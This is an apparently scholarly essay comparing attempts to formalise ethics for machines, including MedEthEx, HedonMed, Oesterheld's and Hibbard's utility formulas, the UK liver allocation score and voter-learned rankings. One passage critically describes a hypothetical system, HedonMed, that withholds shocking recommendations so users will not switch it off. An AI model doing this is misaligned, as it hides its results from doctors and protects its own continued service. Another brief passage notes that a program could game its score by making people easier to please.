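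The program, MedEthEx, deals only with cases where a patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Its three duties are to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. An expert rates how far each act satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from −2 to 2. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the decision is fully autonomous, and 1 if it isn't, for instance because the patient is confused or under pressure.

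Two levels of autonomy, three of preventable harm and three of lost benefit give 18 possible cases. MedEthEx learned a rule for all 18 from four of them and four more examples that reversed the acts in those cases. The rule is to challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any preventable harm or a serious loss of benefit.

Anderson and colleagues say that fixed weights for the duties could not express such rules, and two cases show why. In the first, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs, and a health care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to persuade the patient. Accepting scores 2 for autonomy and −2 for harm, while trying again scores −1 and 2. With equal weights, trying again totals 1 and accepting totals 0, and counting the benefit of a cure would widen the gap. The ethicists thought the worker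 should accept the refusal. A weighted sum gives that answer only if autonomy has more than 4/3 the weight of harm.

In the second case, the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the harm is milder, so accepting the refusal scores 1 for autonomy and −1 for harm, while trying again scores −1 and 1. The learned rule favors trying again. A weighted sum gives the same result only if autonomy has less weight than harm, and no fixed weights meet both this condition and the one from the first case. Unlike a weighted sum, the learned rule can treat a fully autonomous decision as a special case.

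MedEthEx's moral judgements come from the expert who codes the duties and the ethicists who decide the training cases. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that it can learn a principle only where ethicists agree. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), Anderson, Anderson and colleagues still defend deriving principles from cases on which ethicists agree. When asked about duties that remain closely matched, Michael Anderson replied that a machine could choose either one when time ran out.

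### A utilitarian reply

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a machine with several duties still faces the main objection to utilitarian machines, that ethics can't be reduced to numbers. Any machine ethics has to put numbers on values, but the paper suggests this may be no harder than rating one's pain from 1 to 10 for a doctor, which most people dislike but can usually do.

The paper's example is EthEl, a robot the Andersons designed to remind an elderly patient, Edith, to take her medicine. Early on, a reminder scores 0 for avoiding harm, 0 for doing good and −1 for autonomy, while leaving her alone scores 0, 0 and 2. The totals are −1 and 2, so EthEl waits. Hours later, when the missed dose has become dangerous, a reminder scores 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 3, so EthEl should remind her. If leaving her alone still totals 2, coding the intrusion as −2 instead of −1 produces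 a tie. The result can therefore depend on the numbers assigned to duties, just as JEREMY's result can depend on the numbers assigned to pleasure.

The paper's alternative is HedonMed, a hypothetical system that would pursue happiness but accept any option that is good enough. It would count autonomy as part of a patient's welfare, and would override it only in the rare cases where the patient's overall welfare required this. When short of time or information, it would follow rules of thumb and continue calculating in the background.

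Under the paper's definition, a decision is good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. This definition doesn't support the paper's claim that a doctor following the theory will not hesitate to give a drug to Peter, who will die without it, rather than to Paul, who is in mild pain. If the drug is on a shelf, giving it to either man leaves nobody worse off than leaving it there, so both options are good enough and HedonMed could choose Paul. If Paul already has the drug, taking it from him makes him unhappy, so giving it to Peter is not good enough. Favoring Peter in both cases requires comparing the size of his gain with Paul's, as an ordinary utilitarian sum does.

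HedonMed would start with the same expert judgements as EthEl. The paper calls the procedure for setting these initial values "a critical and controversial matter". According to the paper, HedonMed would diverge from EthEl later, as experts revise the values in light of which acts make people happier. To do that, the experts would already need a measure of happiness.

HedonMed would also withhold any recommendation so shocking that its users would all agree to switch the machine off. This would keep it in service, but doctors would see results adjusted to what they would tolerate. They would have no way to discover errors in its calculations or in their own views.

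### Finding preferences in physics

All these designs assume that someone has already identified the people involved. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to remove that assumption. People are physical objects and their preferences are physical processes, so a complete specification should be able to find both in a description of the physical world.

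Oesterheld used a simplified world called a cellular automaton. It consists of cells that are each in one of a few states, such as on or off. The cells change at every time step according to a fixed rule. A history is the full sequence of states. The specification ranks histories in four steps.

1. **List the possible agents.** Any finite set of cells, together with their states at a given time, is a structure, and every structure counts as a possible agent. A grid of nine cells contains 511 of them at each step. There is no test for life, consciousness or personhood.
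2. **Infer what each structure wants.** Treat each possible utility function u as a hypothesis about the purpose of a structure s. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives P(u|s) = P(s|u) × P(u) / P(s). Here P(s|u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have picked s for that place and time. P(u) is the prior, the plausibility of u before looking at s.
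3. **Calculate its welfare.** Take the value that each utility function gives to the history, multiply it by that function's probability, and add up the results.
4. **Add everything up.** Sum the welfare of all structures at all times.

For example, suppose a structure can have only one of two functions. The first assigns 1 to warm histories and 0 to cold ones, and the second assigns 0 to every history. A chooser who wanted warmth would pick this structure with probability 0.1, and an indifferent chooser would pick it with probability 0.001. If the priors are 0.2 for the first function and 0.8 for the second, the probability that the structure has the first function is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.0008), or about 0.96. The structure's welfare in a warm history is therefore also about 0.96.

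If the prior for warmth is 0.001 instead, the same calculation gives about 0.09. Now suppose a second structure has a 0.5 probability of preferring cold under either prior. The sum favours the warm history under the first prior, by 0.96 to 0.5, and the cold history under the second, by 0.5 to 0.09. Both calculations use the same two structures and the same physics.

### How much each structure counts

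Oesterheld's formula contains no separate weights for agents. A rock is supposed to count for nothing because nearly all its probability should go to constant utility functions, which give every history the same value. But this works only if the constant is zero. Oesterheld suggests that utilities might run from 0 to 1, so a rock's function could always equal 1. A world full of such rocks would score as well as a world full of perfectly satisfied people.

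The list of structures also gives some people more weight than others. A brain is a structure, and so is the same brain with one cell removed or one neighbouring cell added. If Bayes' rule assigns similar preferences to all of these, the sum counts one person's wishes many times, and more times if the person has a bigger brain. It also counts a structure again at every time step, so a life of 80 years has about twice the weight of one of 40. Each utility function applies to the entire history, so the wishes of the dead still count.

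Oesterheld acknowledges that the utility functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, although 2u has twice the effect on the sum. Oesterheld proposes ignoring the problem, or hoping that treating everyone alike when inferring their utility functions is fair enough.

Bayes' rule can't determine the scale of a utility function. A chooser maximising u would pick the same structures as one maximising 2u, so no observation can change the relative probability of the two functions. The structure's preferences enter the sum as 1.5u if the prior divides its probability equally between them, and as 1.1u if it gives nine tenths to u. This wouldn't matter if the division were the same for every agent, because everyone's preferences would be scaled by the same factor. But Oesterheld's suggested prior favours functions with short descriptions, and doubling a function may lengthen some descriptions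 more than others.

The length of a description also depends on the programming language. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) recalls a 2009 proof about a similar measure, which scores a machine's intelligence across all possible environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The proof shows that for any environment, there is a language that makes the score depend almost entirely on how the machine performs there. Oesterheld calls the priors "ultimately subjective" and leaves this part of the specification open, along with the definition of a rational choice, which decision theorists dispute and which affects P(s|u).

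No computer could run the specification. It sums over all structures and all possible utility functions, the suggested prior is uncomputable, and applying it to the real world would require information about every particle. Oesterheld notes that this also makes the specification hard to assess as an ethical theory, because nobody can check whether trivial agents with trivial preferences would dominate the total. But the formula makes its moral choices easier to find, since they are all in the priors, the list of structures and the sum.

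### Hibbard's utility functions for AI

Hibbard argues that a utility function can represent rules, because it can represent any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of outcomes. Each outcome is the machine's entire history of actions and observations, and a programmer could score it by the number and seriousness of the rule violations it contains. When every option breaks some rule, the machine can still choose the one with the best score.

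Hibbard calls this utilitarian ethics for AI, although a machine that only counts lies takes no account of anyone's welfare. Translating a rule into a utility function can also change the rule. A machine that minimises its total number of lies will tell one today to avoid telling two tomorrow, while someone who believes that lying is always wrong will refuse. Another function could rank histories by how late the first lie comes, and the programmer would have to decide which function represents the rule correctly.

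Hibbard's own proposal is closer to utilitarianism. One program observes people and learns a model of each person. A second program then acts in the world. To evaluate a possible future, it has each modelled person explore a simulation of that future and score it from 0 to 1, then averages the scores. It uses people's present values, because a program that used their future values could raise its score by making people easier to please. It also counts only the people who exist when it evaluates its options, so it gains nothing by creating people who are easily satisfied.

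Hibbard compares the 0-to-1 limit to "one person, one vote", but the limit caps people's influence without making their influence equal. Suppose two people score future F at 0.6 and future G at 0.4, while a third scores them at 0 and 1. G wins by an average of 0.6 to 0.4, although most people prefer F. If the program rescaled each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, F would win by an average of 0.67 to 0.33.

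Death causes another difficulty. If three people's scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7. If the third person dies and the program drops them from the list, the average rises to 0.9, so a machine that maximises the average could do better by letting dissatisfied people die. Hibbard keeps the dead on the list with a score of 0, which lowers the average to 0.6. In a discussion of Rawls, he also considers a machine that maximises the lowest score. Scoring the dead as 0 doesn't work there, because one dead person would keep the minimum at 0 whatever the machine did for the living.

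As a compromise, Hibbard passes each score through a curve that rises more slowly at higher scores, then averages the results. Any such curve gives some priority to people with low scores, but the proposal doesn't specify how much. Suppose one future gives two people scores of 1 and 0.1, and another gives both of them 0.5. The second future has the higher average if the curve is a square root (0.71 to 0.66), but the first does if the curve raises scores to the power of 0.9 (0.56 to 0.54).

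### Whether utilitarianism is easier to formalise

In a companion essay published by Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld argues that preference utilitarianism suits machines because its rivals are harder to formalise. Rules about acts rely on distinctions such as that between killing and letting die. They also depend on consequences, since people object to someone bending a forefinger only when it is on the trigger of a gun pointed at a person. A machine may not represent causes in a way that separates direct from indirect consequences. Oesterheld also rejects hedonism, because it seems impossible to define pleasure for every kind of agent without referring to preferences.

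Gips, however, worried about measuring pleasure and thought that rule-based theories "seem to offer more hope". His example was the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten rules, which includes not deceiving and keeping promises. Gips expected conflicts between the rules to be the hard part. Gert allowed a violation if an impartial rational person could publicly support it, a test Gips found reasonable but hard to program.

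Later research suggests that other ethical theories can be programmed too. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 works and listed seven applied frameworks for utilitarianism and seven for deontology. Others apply virtue ethics or the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. Woodgate and Ajmeri found that researchers discuss utilitarianism much more than some other principles, but they suggest that this may be because it is so well known.

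A fair comparison should also hold each theory to the same standard. JEREMY is simple because the user enters how much pleasure each person would get. A program for a rule-based theory could be just as simple if the user told it which acts were lies and how serious they were. MedEthEx works in much this way. Both kinds of theory are harder to program if the machine has to work out these inputs itself. "Lie" is hard to define, and Oesterheld's attempt to define "preference" led to a formula that no computer can run. Utilitarianism still has the advantage that its last step, addition, is already precise.

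Even if utilitarianism were more precise than other theories, that would not show that a machine ought to be utilitarian. A program that always chooses the first option in alphabetical order is easier to write than any of these. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* avoids this mistake by defending its theory on other grounds and treating ease of programming as a bonus.

Critics of machine ethics often object that following a principle strictly would lead to something nobody wants, such as doctors killing patients for their organs. Oesterheld also replies that if nobody wants it, a machine that satisfies preferences won't do it. This reply works when everyone agrees, but if some people want the organs and others fear for their lives, the result depends on how the machine weighs their preferences. Under Oesterheld's own formula, even unanimous human opposition might not stop the machine,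 because humans are only some of the structures whose preferences it sums.

A commentator quoted by Robohub makes a more modest case for calculating consequences, which is that any plausible moral theory gives them some weight. A robot that can predict consequences can therefore take account of one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't determine the right act all things considered. An engineer who accepts this could build the prediction step without deciding whether to add up the results, check them against a list of duties, or show them to a person.

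## Allocating donor livers by life-years gained, 2018 to 2026

The machines in the last section were prototypes and paper designs, but an algorithm with a similar structure has helped decide who gets a donated liver in the United Kingdom since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, runs it as part of the National Liver Offering Scheme. The algorithm uses statistics on past patients to predict how long each person on the waiting list would live with and without a particular liver, and it offers the liver first to the person for whom the difference is largest.

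This scheme specifies most of what a utilitarian algorithm needs. It counts the patients on the list, measures their welfare as time alive over the next five years, and gives a day the same weight for everyone. In the official evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe it as the first scheme they know of that offers organs by predicted benefit.

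### How the score works

For each patient, the algorithm estimates two survival curves, which give the probability of being alive on each day of the next five years. One curve, S₁, assumes a transplant from this donor. The other, S₀, assumes that the patient stays on the waiting list. The Transplant Benefit Score is the area between them:

TBS = ∫ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 5 years.

The area under a survival curve is the expected number of days alive. Suppose that over the 1,826 days a patient's chance of being alive averages 85 per cent with a transplant and 40 per cent without one. The expected totals are 1,552 and 730 days, so the score is the difference, 822.

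According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. These include the patient's age, blood tests and type of liver disease, and the donor's age and body mass index. A patient's score is therefore different for each liver.

The baseline curve, S₀, is hard to estimate because doctors had usually given livers to the sickest patients, whose records as waiting patients then ended. Ignoring this would make waiting look safer than it is. NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, describes giving extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting. If half of a group had received transplants, for example, each remaining patient would count about twice. But few people are still waiting after two years, so there was little evidence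 for the last three years of the curve. When the agency's working group updated the models, it chose a "simulated" baseline curve, which it had estimated with help from other registries.

The score is used only for livers from donors who died of brain injury, and it ranks the adults and larger children waiting for one. Patients in immediate danger come first, in order of waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the patients themselves.

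The program also uses a lottery to protect patients whose main gain from a transplant isn't extra time alive. These patients have "variant syndromes", conditions such as intractable itch that the usual measures of liver disease don't capture. Before ranking anyone by benefit, the program randomly assigns each liver to either the main list or a separate list for these patients, which is ordered by waiting time. The presentation gave the separate list a 3 per cent chance. Over the scheme's first seven and a half years, that list received 10 per cent of the livers that reached this stage, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* of October 2025.

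Even among the patients the scheme ranks, giving each liver to the patient who would gain the most doesn't guarantee the largest total gain. Suppose today's liver would give Ann 1,000 extra days and Bob 900. Tomorrow's liver would also give Ann 1,000, but Bob can't use it, and the next patient would gain only 500. Giving Ann today's liver and the next patient tomorrow's produces 1,500 days in total, while giving Bob today's and Ann tomorrow's produces 1,900. Because tomorrow's donors aren't known when today's liver is allocated, the scheme only approximates maximising life-years.

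### Need, outcome or benefit

Before adopting the score, NHS Blood and Transplant compared three rules. Ranking by need puts the patient with the shortest predicted survival without a transplant first. Ranking by "utility", which here means outcome after surgery, puts the patient with the longest predicted survival after a transplant first. Ranking by benefit uses the difference. The rules can choose three different people:

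| Patient | Days without transplant | Days with transplant | Gain | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,200 | 1,100 | Need |
| B | 1,400 | 1,750 | 350 | Outcome |
| C | 400 | 1,650 | 1,250 | Benefit |

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, published an explainer with the case for and against each rule. Ranking by need is easy to understand, and doctors can predict which patients are most likely to die waiting, but the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant. Ranking by outcome gets the most years of life from each liver but leaves the sickest more likely to die on the list. Ranking by benefit is a compromise between the two, and the hardest to check, because it requires predicting both the risk of dying while waiting and survival after a transplant.

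The agency simulated all three rules on 1,287 people who joined the list in 2013, with livers from 629 donors.

| Rule | Died, or became too ill and left the list | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Outcome | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The agency told hospitals that the new benefit-based scheme could save 45 more lives a year on the waiting list. Ranking by need would have saved as many, and would have produced 606 (89 per cent) of the 681 extra patient-years expected from the benefit-based scheme. The difference of 75 patient-years is about three weeks for each person on the list.

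The simulation counted survival from the day a patient joined the waiting list. This was a choice about who counts, because counting from the day of the transplant would have left out everyone who never had one. A rule that looks good for people who receive livers may be bad for those still waiting.

### Results since 2018

Allen and colleagues compared national records from before the scheme with those from its first two years. Deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), survival after joining the list rose (p = 0.005), and survival after a transplant didn't get worse. They concluded that the scheme had met its objectives.

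The later record is less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. NHS Blood and Transplant found no significant change in survival a year after a transplant. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and the supply of livers affects outcomes however patients are ranked. The share of patients who got a transplant within a year varied between 59 and 74 per cent.

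The early improvement is also hard to attribute to the score. The old system offered livers to regional centres, which mostly chose their sickest suitable patient. The new one introduced a national list and ranking by benefit on the same day. In the simulation, ranking by need prevented just as many deaths, so the national list may explain much of the fall. Transplant teams can also decline an offer. By September 2025, 2,389 of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors had gone to patients on the main list through named offers.

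### Why younger patients score lower

A 2024 modelling study examined how the score treats age. The researchers started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the list. The researchers calculated each person's score from their age and blood results, using representative synthetic data for the other inputs.

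| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, a British score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by the measures used in the United States and much of continental Europe, but the older group's median score was almost twice as high. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to expect an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

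Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant, where the groups are 598 days apart. They are only 26 days apart after a transplant, because survival beyond 1,826 days (five years) isn't counted. Doctors list only patients they expect to survive at least five years after surgery, so the patients' outcomes differ little within that period. The score therefore ranks patients much as a ranking by need would, which may be why the two rules did almost equally well in the simulation.

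To see how much the window leaves out, suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, and a 65-year-old would live nine months without one and 12 years with one.

| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | **4.25** |
| 10 | 7.5 | **9.25** |
| 15 | **12.5** | 11.25 |
| All | **27.5** | 11.25 |

The five-year score includes less than a tenth of the younger patient's gain but more than a third of the older patient's. Their order changes only if the scoring window is longer than 13.75 years.

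Evidence from real patients suggests a smaller reversal. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who did and didn't receive a transplant over a longer period. The gain was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years at 70 and over. These figures also count survival only up to a limit, so they leave out some of the years the youngest patients may gain. They don't support a twofold advantage for older patients, nor do they show that the youngest always gain most.

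PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, says that the scheme measured benefit over five years because longer-term data weren't available at the start, and that this underestimates the benefit for younger people. Defenders of the score can answer that it corrected an earlier imbalance. After 2018, a larger share of livers went to older patients, and death rates became equal across ages. Whether equal death rates are the right goal is a separate question from whether the score measures life-years correctly.

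### Implausible predictions

Patients with liver cancer have two separate models, which include the size and number of their tumours. The agency fitted the original waiting-list model for cancer to data from 660 people, compared with 3,859 for everyone else. Because the agency fitted the models separately, adding a tumour to a patient's record may not lower their predicted survival without a transplant. If it raises that prediction, it can lower the patient's priority.

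By 2019 the committee monitoring the scheme was worried about how few cancer patients were getting named offers, and the agency's liver advisory group set up a working group. In March 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues published a letter about the problem in *The Lancet*. In its title, they called the algorithm's output "implausible" and stressed the importance of transparency. Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe (2023), in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, replied to correspondence about the letter that July. PSC Support and the other organisations cite both publications when they describe an adjustment to the algorithm meant to correct an unintended consequence for cancer patients. In 2025 they were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

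The working group's paper shows how a technical default can affect priority. The models included the year each patient joined the list, so new patients had to be assigned one of the years in the data. The original version used the earliest, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. In the non-cancer model, 2006 had the highest death rate of the seven years, about 1.5 times the rate in 2012. If new patients without cancer had a risk closer to that of 2012, the score exaggerated how dangerous it was for them to wait. In the cancer model, the estimated death rate in 2011 was 2.6 times the rate in 2009, although the small numbers made this very uncertain. The group recommended using the most recent years instead, and the agency updated the models in October 2022.

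In the working group's revised model for patients without cancer, being in hospital cut the estimated death rate on the waiting list by 45 per cent. A patient ill enough to need a hospital bed would therefore appear to be at lower risk without a transplant, and would score lower. One possible explanation is that the sickest inpatients had received livers quickly and so dropped out of the waiting-list data. In May 2023 the agency set the effect of being in hospital to zero.

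Allen and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as part of the scheme, since the agency investigates signs that the scheme may be disadvantaging some patients. That is a fair defence of the institution, but it also means the code can't be left to run by itself. In September 2019 an untested software change altered the number of patients who appeared as named candidates, and it took eight days to remove. During the first wave of the pandemic, officials let centres give livers to any clinically urgent patient instead of the named one.

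*Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a benefit score that uses one model for both groups, which would put them on the same scale. The score's predictions would still need to be checked against patients' actual outcomes.

### Prediction errors and value choices

The baseline year and the hospital factor were prediction errors that better data could correct. The five-year limit is partly a prediction problem too, because survival is harder to predict over 30 years than over five. But even with perfect forecasts, someone would have to decide whether a young patient's thirtieth year should count against an older patient's third. Someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim to be rescued might want a limit so that a long life expectancy doesn't settle every case.

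Leaving quality of life out of the score is a value judgment, because it makes a day of severe illness on the waiting list count the same as a healthy day after a transplant. One patient told the charities about spending more than three years on the list and, by the second year, being unable to do anything but nap on the sofa: "I wasn't living; I was existing."

Discounting days on the waiting list wouldn't by itself put younger patients first. If a day of waiting is worth half a healthy day, the study's median survival figures give the younger patient a gain of 1,573 − 430.5 = 1,142.5 healthy days and the older patient 1,599 − 131.5 = 1,467.5. The older patient stays ahead at any weight that applies to both. But if a constant itch reduces the value of the younger patient's waiting days to 0.2, while the older patient's are worth 0.9, the gains become about 1,401 and 1,362, and the younger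 patient comes first. The scheme avoids comparing patients' quality of life by treating all days alive as equal.

Accurate predictions can raise questions of value too. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) note that a patient's hepatitis C status may partly be a proxy for drug injection or drinking. They imagine two patients with the same raised risk of rejecting a new liver, one because of their immune system and the other because they are unlikely to take their medicine. A rule that maximises life-years treats the two alike. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues find no ethically relevant difference between the two predictions and defend using behavioural predictions because this would produce more benefit from scarce organs. Someone who thinks it unfair to penalise people for things they haven't yet done could accept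 that the predictions are accurate and still object to using them.

### The review and the return to need

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025 and presented draft recommendations to patients that September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts, describes what the draft proposed:

- a score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD
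- no use of age as an "unadjusted variable"
- one system for chronic liver disease, cancer and variant syndromes, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses
- an appeals process for patients who want to challenge their priority
- a simpler formula, with a calculator that shows how it produces a score

The draft linked the longer waits of patients with this disease to the weight given to age. Doctors typically diagnose the disease in people in their twenties or thirties. The draft also held that risk of death alone doesn't capture need. It responded to criticism that the scheme was too complex and not transparent enough, and acknowledged that few validated tools measure quality of life in these patients.

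If the agency adopts these proposals, it will no longer rank patients by life-years gained. In its own simulation, ranking by need instead lost 75 of 5,262 patient-years, or 1.4 per cent. The simulation didn't include quality of life or extra points, so the loss under the new formula could be larger or smaller.

Ranking by need wouldn't by itself remove the age difference. If the agency kept the present predictions of survival without a transplant, the older group in the 2024 study would still come first, with a predicted 263 days against 861 for the younger group. The recommendation on age is therefore important, but the word "unadjusted" doesn't specify what the adjustment should be. The agency must also decide how many points to give a constant itch relative to a 10 per cent risk of death, and how many extra points to give each diagnosis. Patients could at least see and dispute those numbers.

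PSC Support wants centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, until the new system has been shown to work. It calls this discretion a lifeline for some patients because doctors can use it to help people the score disadvantages. It also reports that some changes to the scheme had not been made more than five years after experts recommended them.

According to the British Liver Trust's explainer, the agency's medical director and senior managers would make the final decision after consultation with patients and doctors. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. He thanked the review committee and Doug Thorburn, a co-author of the official evaluation. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the critical letter in *The Lancet*, will lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford. The announcement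 gave no date for a new score.

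## Rankings learned from people and elicited from language models, 2017 to 2026

The British transplant agency still has to decide how many points a constant itch is worth. It could instead ask people to compare pairs of cases and let a program work out the points from their answers. Conitzer (2024) argues in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* that ethics, unlike probability and game theory, has no precise mathematical framework that experts broadly accept. Conitzer therefore thinks the most promising approach for now is for AI systems to learn from human moral decisions, although those are imperfect too. If this works, the people who answer the questions might make the moral choices instead of the designers.

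### Averaging 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system of this kind for self-driving cars. Their data contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people on Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill.

The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the victims of each type, such as women, male athletes, female doctors and dogs. The others give the total number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The system then works in three steps:

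1. **Learn each voter's weights.** A voter's utility for an outcome x is β·x, which means multiplying each feature by that voter's weight for it and adding up the results. The model assumes that the voter prefers x to z with probability Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The program finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.
2. **Average the weights of all the voters.**
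3. **Choose.** In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

Averaging in advance lets the car decide in a fraction of a second. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the last step only for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle it.

This calculation resembles a utilitarian sum, except that it adds up voters' opinions about what should happen to strangers instead of the welfare of the people in the crash. If voters on average prefer saving fit people to large ones, the car will give a fit person's life more weight, even if both people would lose equally good lives.

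The averaging also determines how much each voter counts. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once a single averaged model represents all voters, the outcome with the highest average utility is a winner under many common voting rules. The choice among those rules may therefore not matter after averaging, but a vote on the individual preferences can give a different result. If two voters each prefer outcome X to outcome Y by 1 unit of utility and a third prefers Y by 3 units, X wins the vote two to one, but Y's average utility is higher by a third of a unit.

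The unit comes from how consistently people answer. Under the model, the first two voters would choose X 84 per cent of the time, and the third would choose Y 99.9 per cent of the time. More consistent voters therefore count for more. Their consistency might reflect deep conviction, or only a simple habit such as always sparing the pedestrians.

In practice, averaging the voter models rarely changed the choice. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a scoring vote among the separate voter models on 3,000 test dilemmas, and the two matched 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. Both methods relied on the fitted models, though, and nobody knows what the real voters would have chosen together. The program estimated 23 weights for each voter from only about 14 choices. In simulations with 20 features, even 30 choices per voter gave the right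 winner only about 75 per cent of the time.

Noothigattu and colleagues cite later work that predicts choices better by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution. But under this assumption, the program will tend to treat a voter with unusual views and few recorded choices as more typical than they are. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) shows that many well-known voting rules also agree under other definitions of the winning option, but leaves open how to stop people from manipulating the result. When weights are averaged, one obvious way to manipulate it is to answer more rigidly than one really feels.

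The choice of features made more difference. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. The car can rank hitting a man against hitting a woman only if gender is a feature; otherwise the two outcomes tie. Voters could make a feature irrelevant by ignoring it, but they couldn't add one, and the list leaves out how likely each person is to die and how badly the survivors would be hurt. The formula is also linear, so a fifth child's death counts as much as the first, even if voters disagree.

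Someone also has to choose the voters. In a related project, researchers applied the same approach to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides where to send donated food. They surveyed a few dozen people who give, receive, deliver or manage the food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time. These voters knew far more about the decision than visitors to a website would, but a charity could also justify asking the people who eat the food.

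### Twenty-six people and the heart waiting list

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object to asking people which of two patients should come first. They argue that such questions confuse means with ends, and that people should decide what a transplant system ought to achieve while an optimiser works out which patients to choose.

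Their questions therefore compared the results of whole policies. In one example, the second policy gained more years of life per donor heart than the first (10.4 against 9.7) and had higher one-year survival on the waiting list (67.4 per cent against 53.5), but it gave transplants to a smaller share of patients from disadvantaged communities (57.2 per cent against 62.6). The program chose each question to rule out as many of the remaining sets of weights as it could, and needed about 40 questions per person.

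Twenty-six members of academic communities finished the survey, 14 of them with doctorates. The study excluded another 22 people who stopped partway.

| Result of the policy | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Transplants within a year of listing | 0.12 |
| Transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 |
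| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 |

A person's learned weights correctly predicted 76 per cent of their answers to ten further questions. Zilberstein and colleagues also gave people's answers and written explanations to language models, none of which predicted better than the weights.

Zilberstein and colleagues point out that averaging the weights amounts to maximising utilitarian welfare over the respondents' utilities, and that it requires normalising everyone's weights in the same way. They make the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, but mention that the weights could add up to 1 instead. Suppose one respondent cares only about life-years, and another cares equally about life-years and fairness. If the weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 for life-years and 0.25 for fairness. If the squares add up to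 1, the averages are about 0.85 and 0.35. A reform that lowers the life-years score by 0.1 and raises the fairness score by 0.27 makes things worse under the first pair of averages and better under the second.

The scales for the six results also affect how they trade off against each other. The study's scale for life-years ran from 5 to 22, and its scale for transplants to disadvantaged patients from 20 to 80 per cent. Suppose one person cares only about life-years and another only about disadvantaged patients. Averaging their weights puts half on each scale, so one extra life-year per heart is worth a 3.5 percentage point increase in the share of transplants going to disadvantaged patients. If the life-years scale had stopped at 13.5, the same preferences would have made a life-year worth 7 points.

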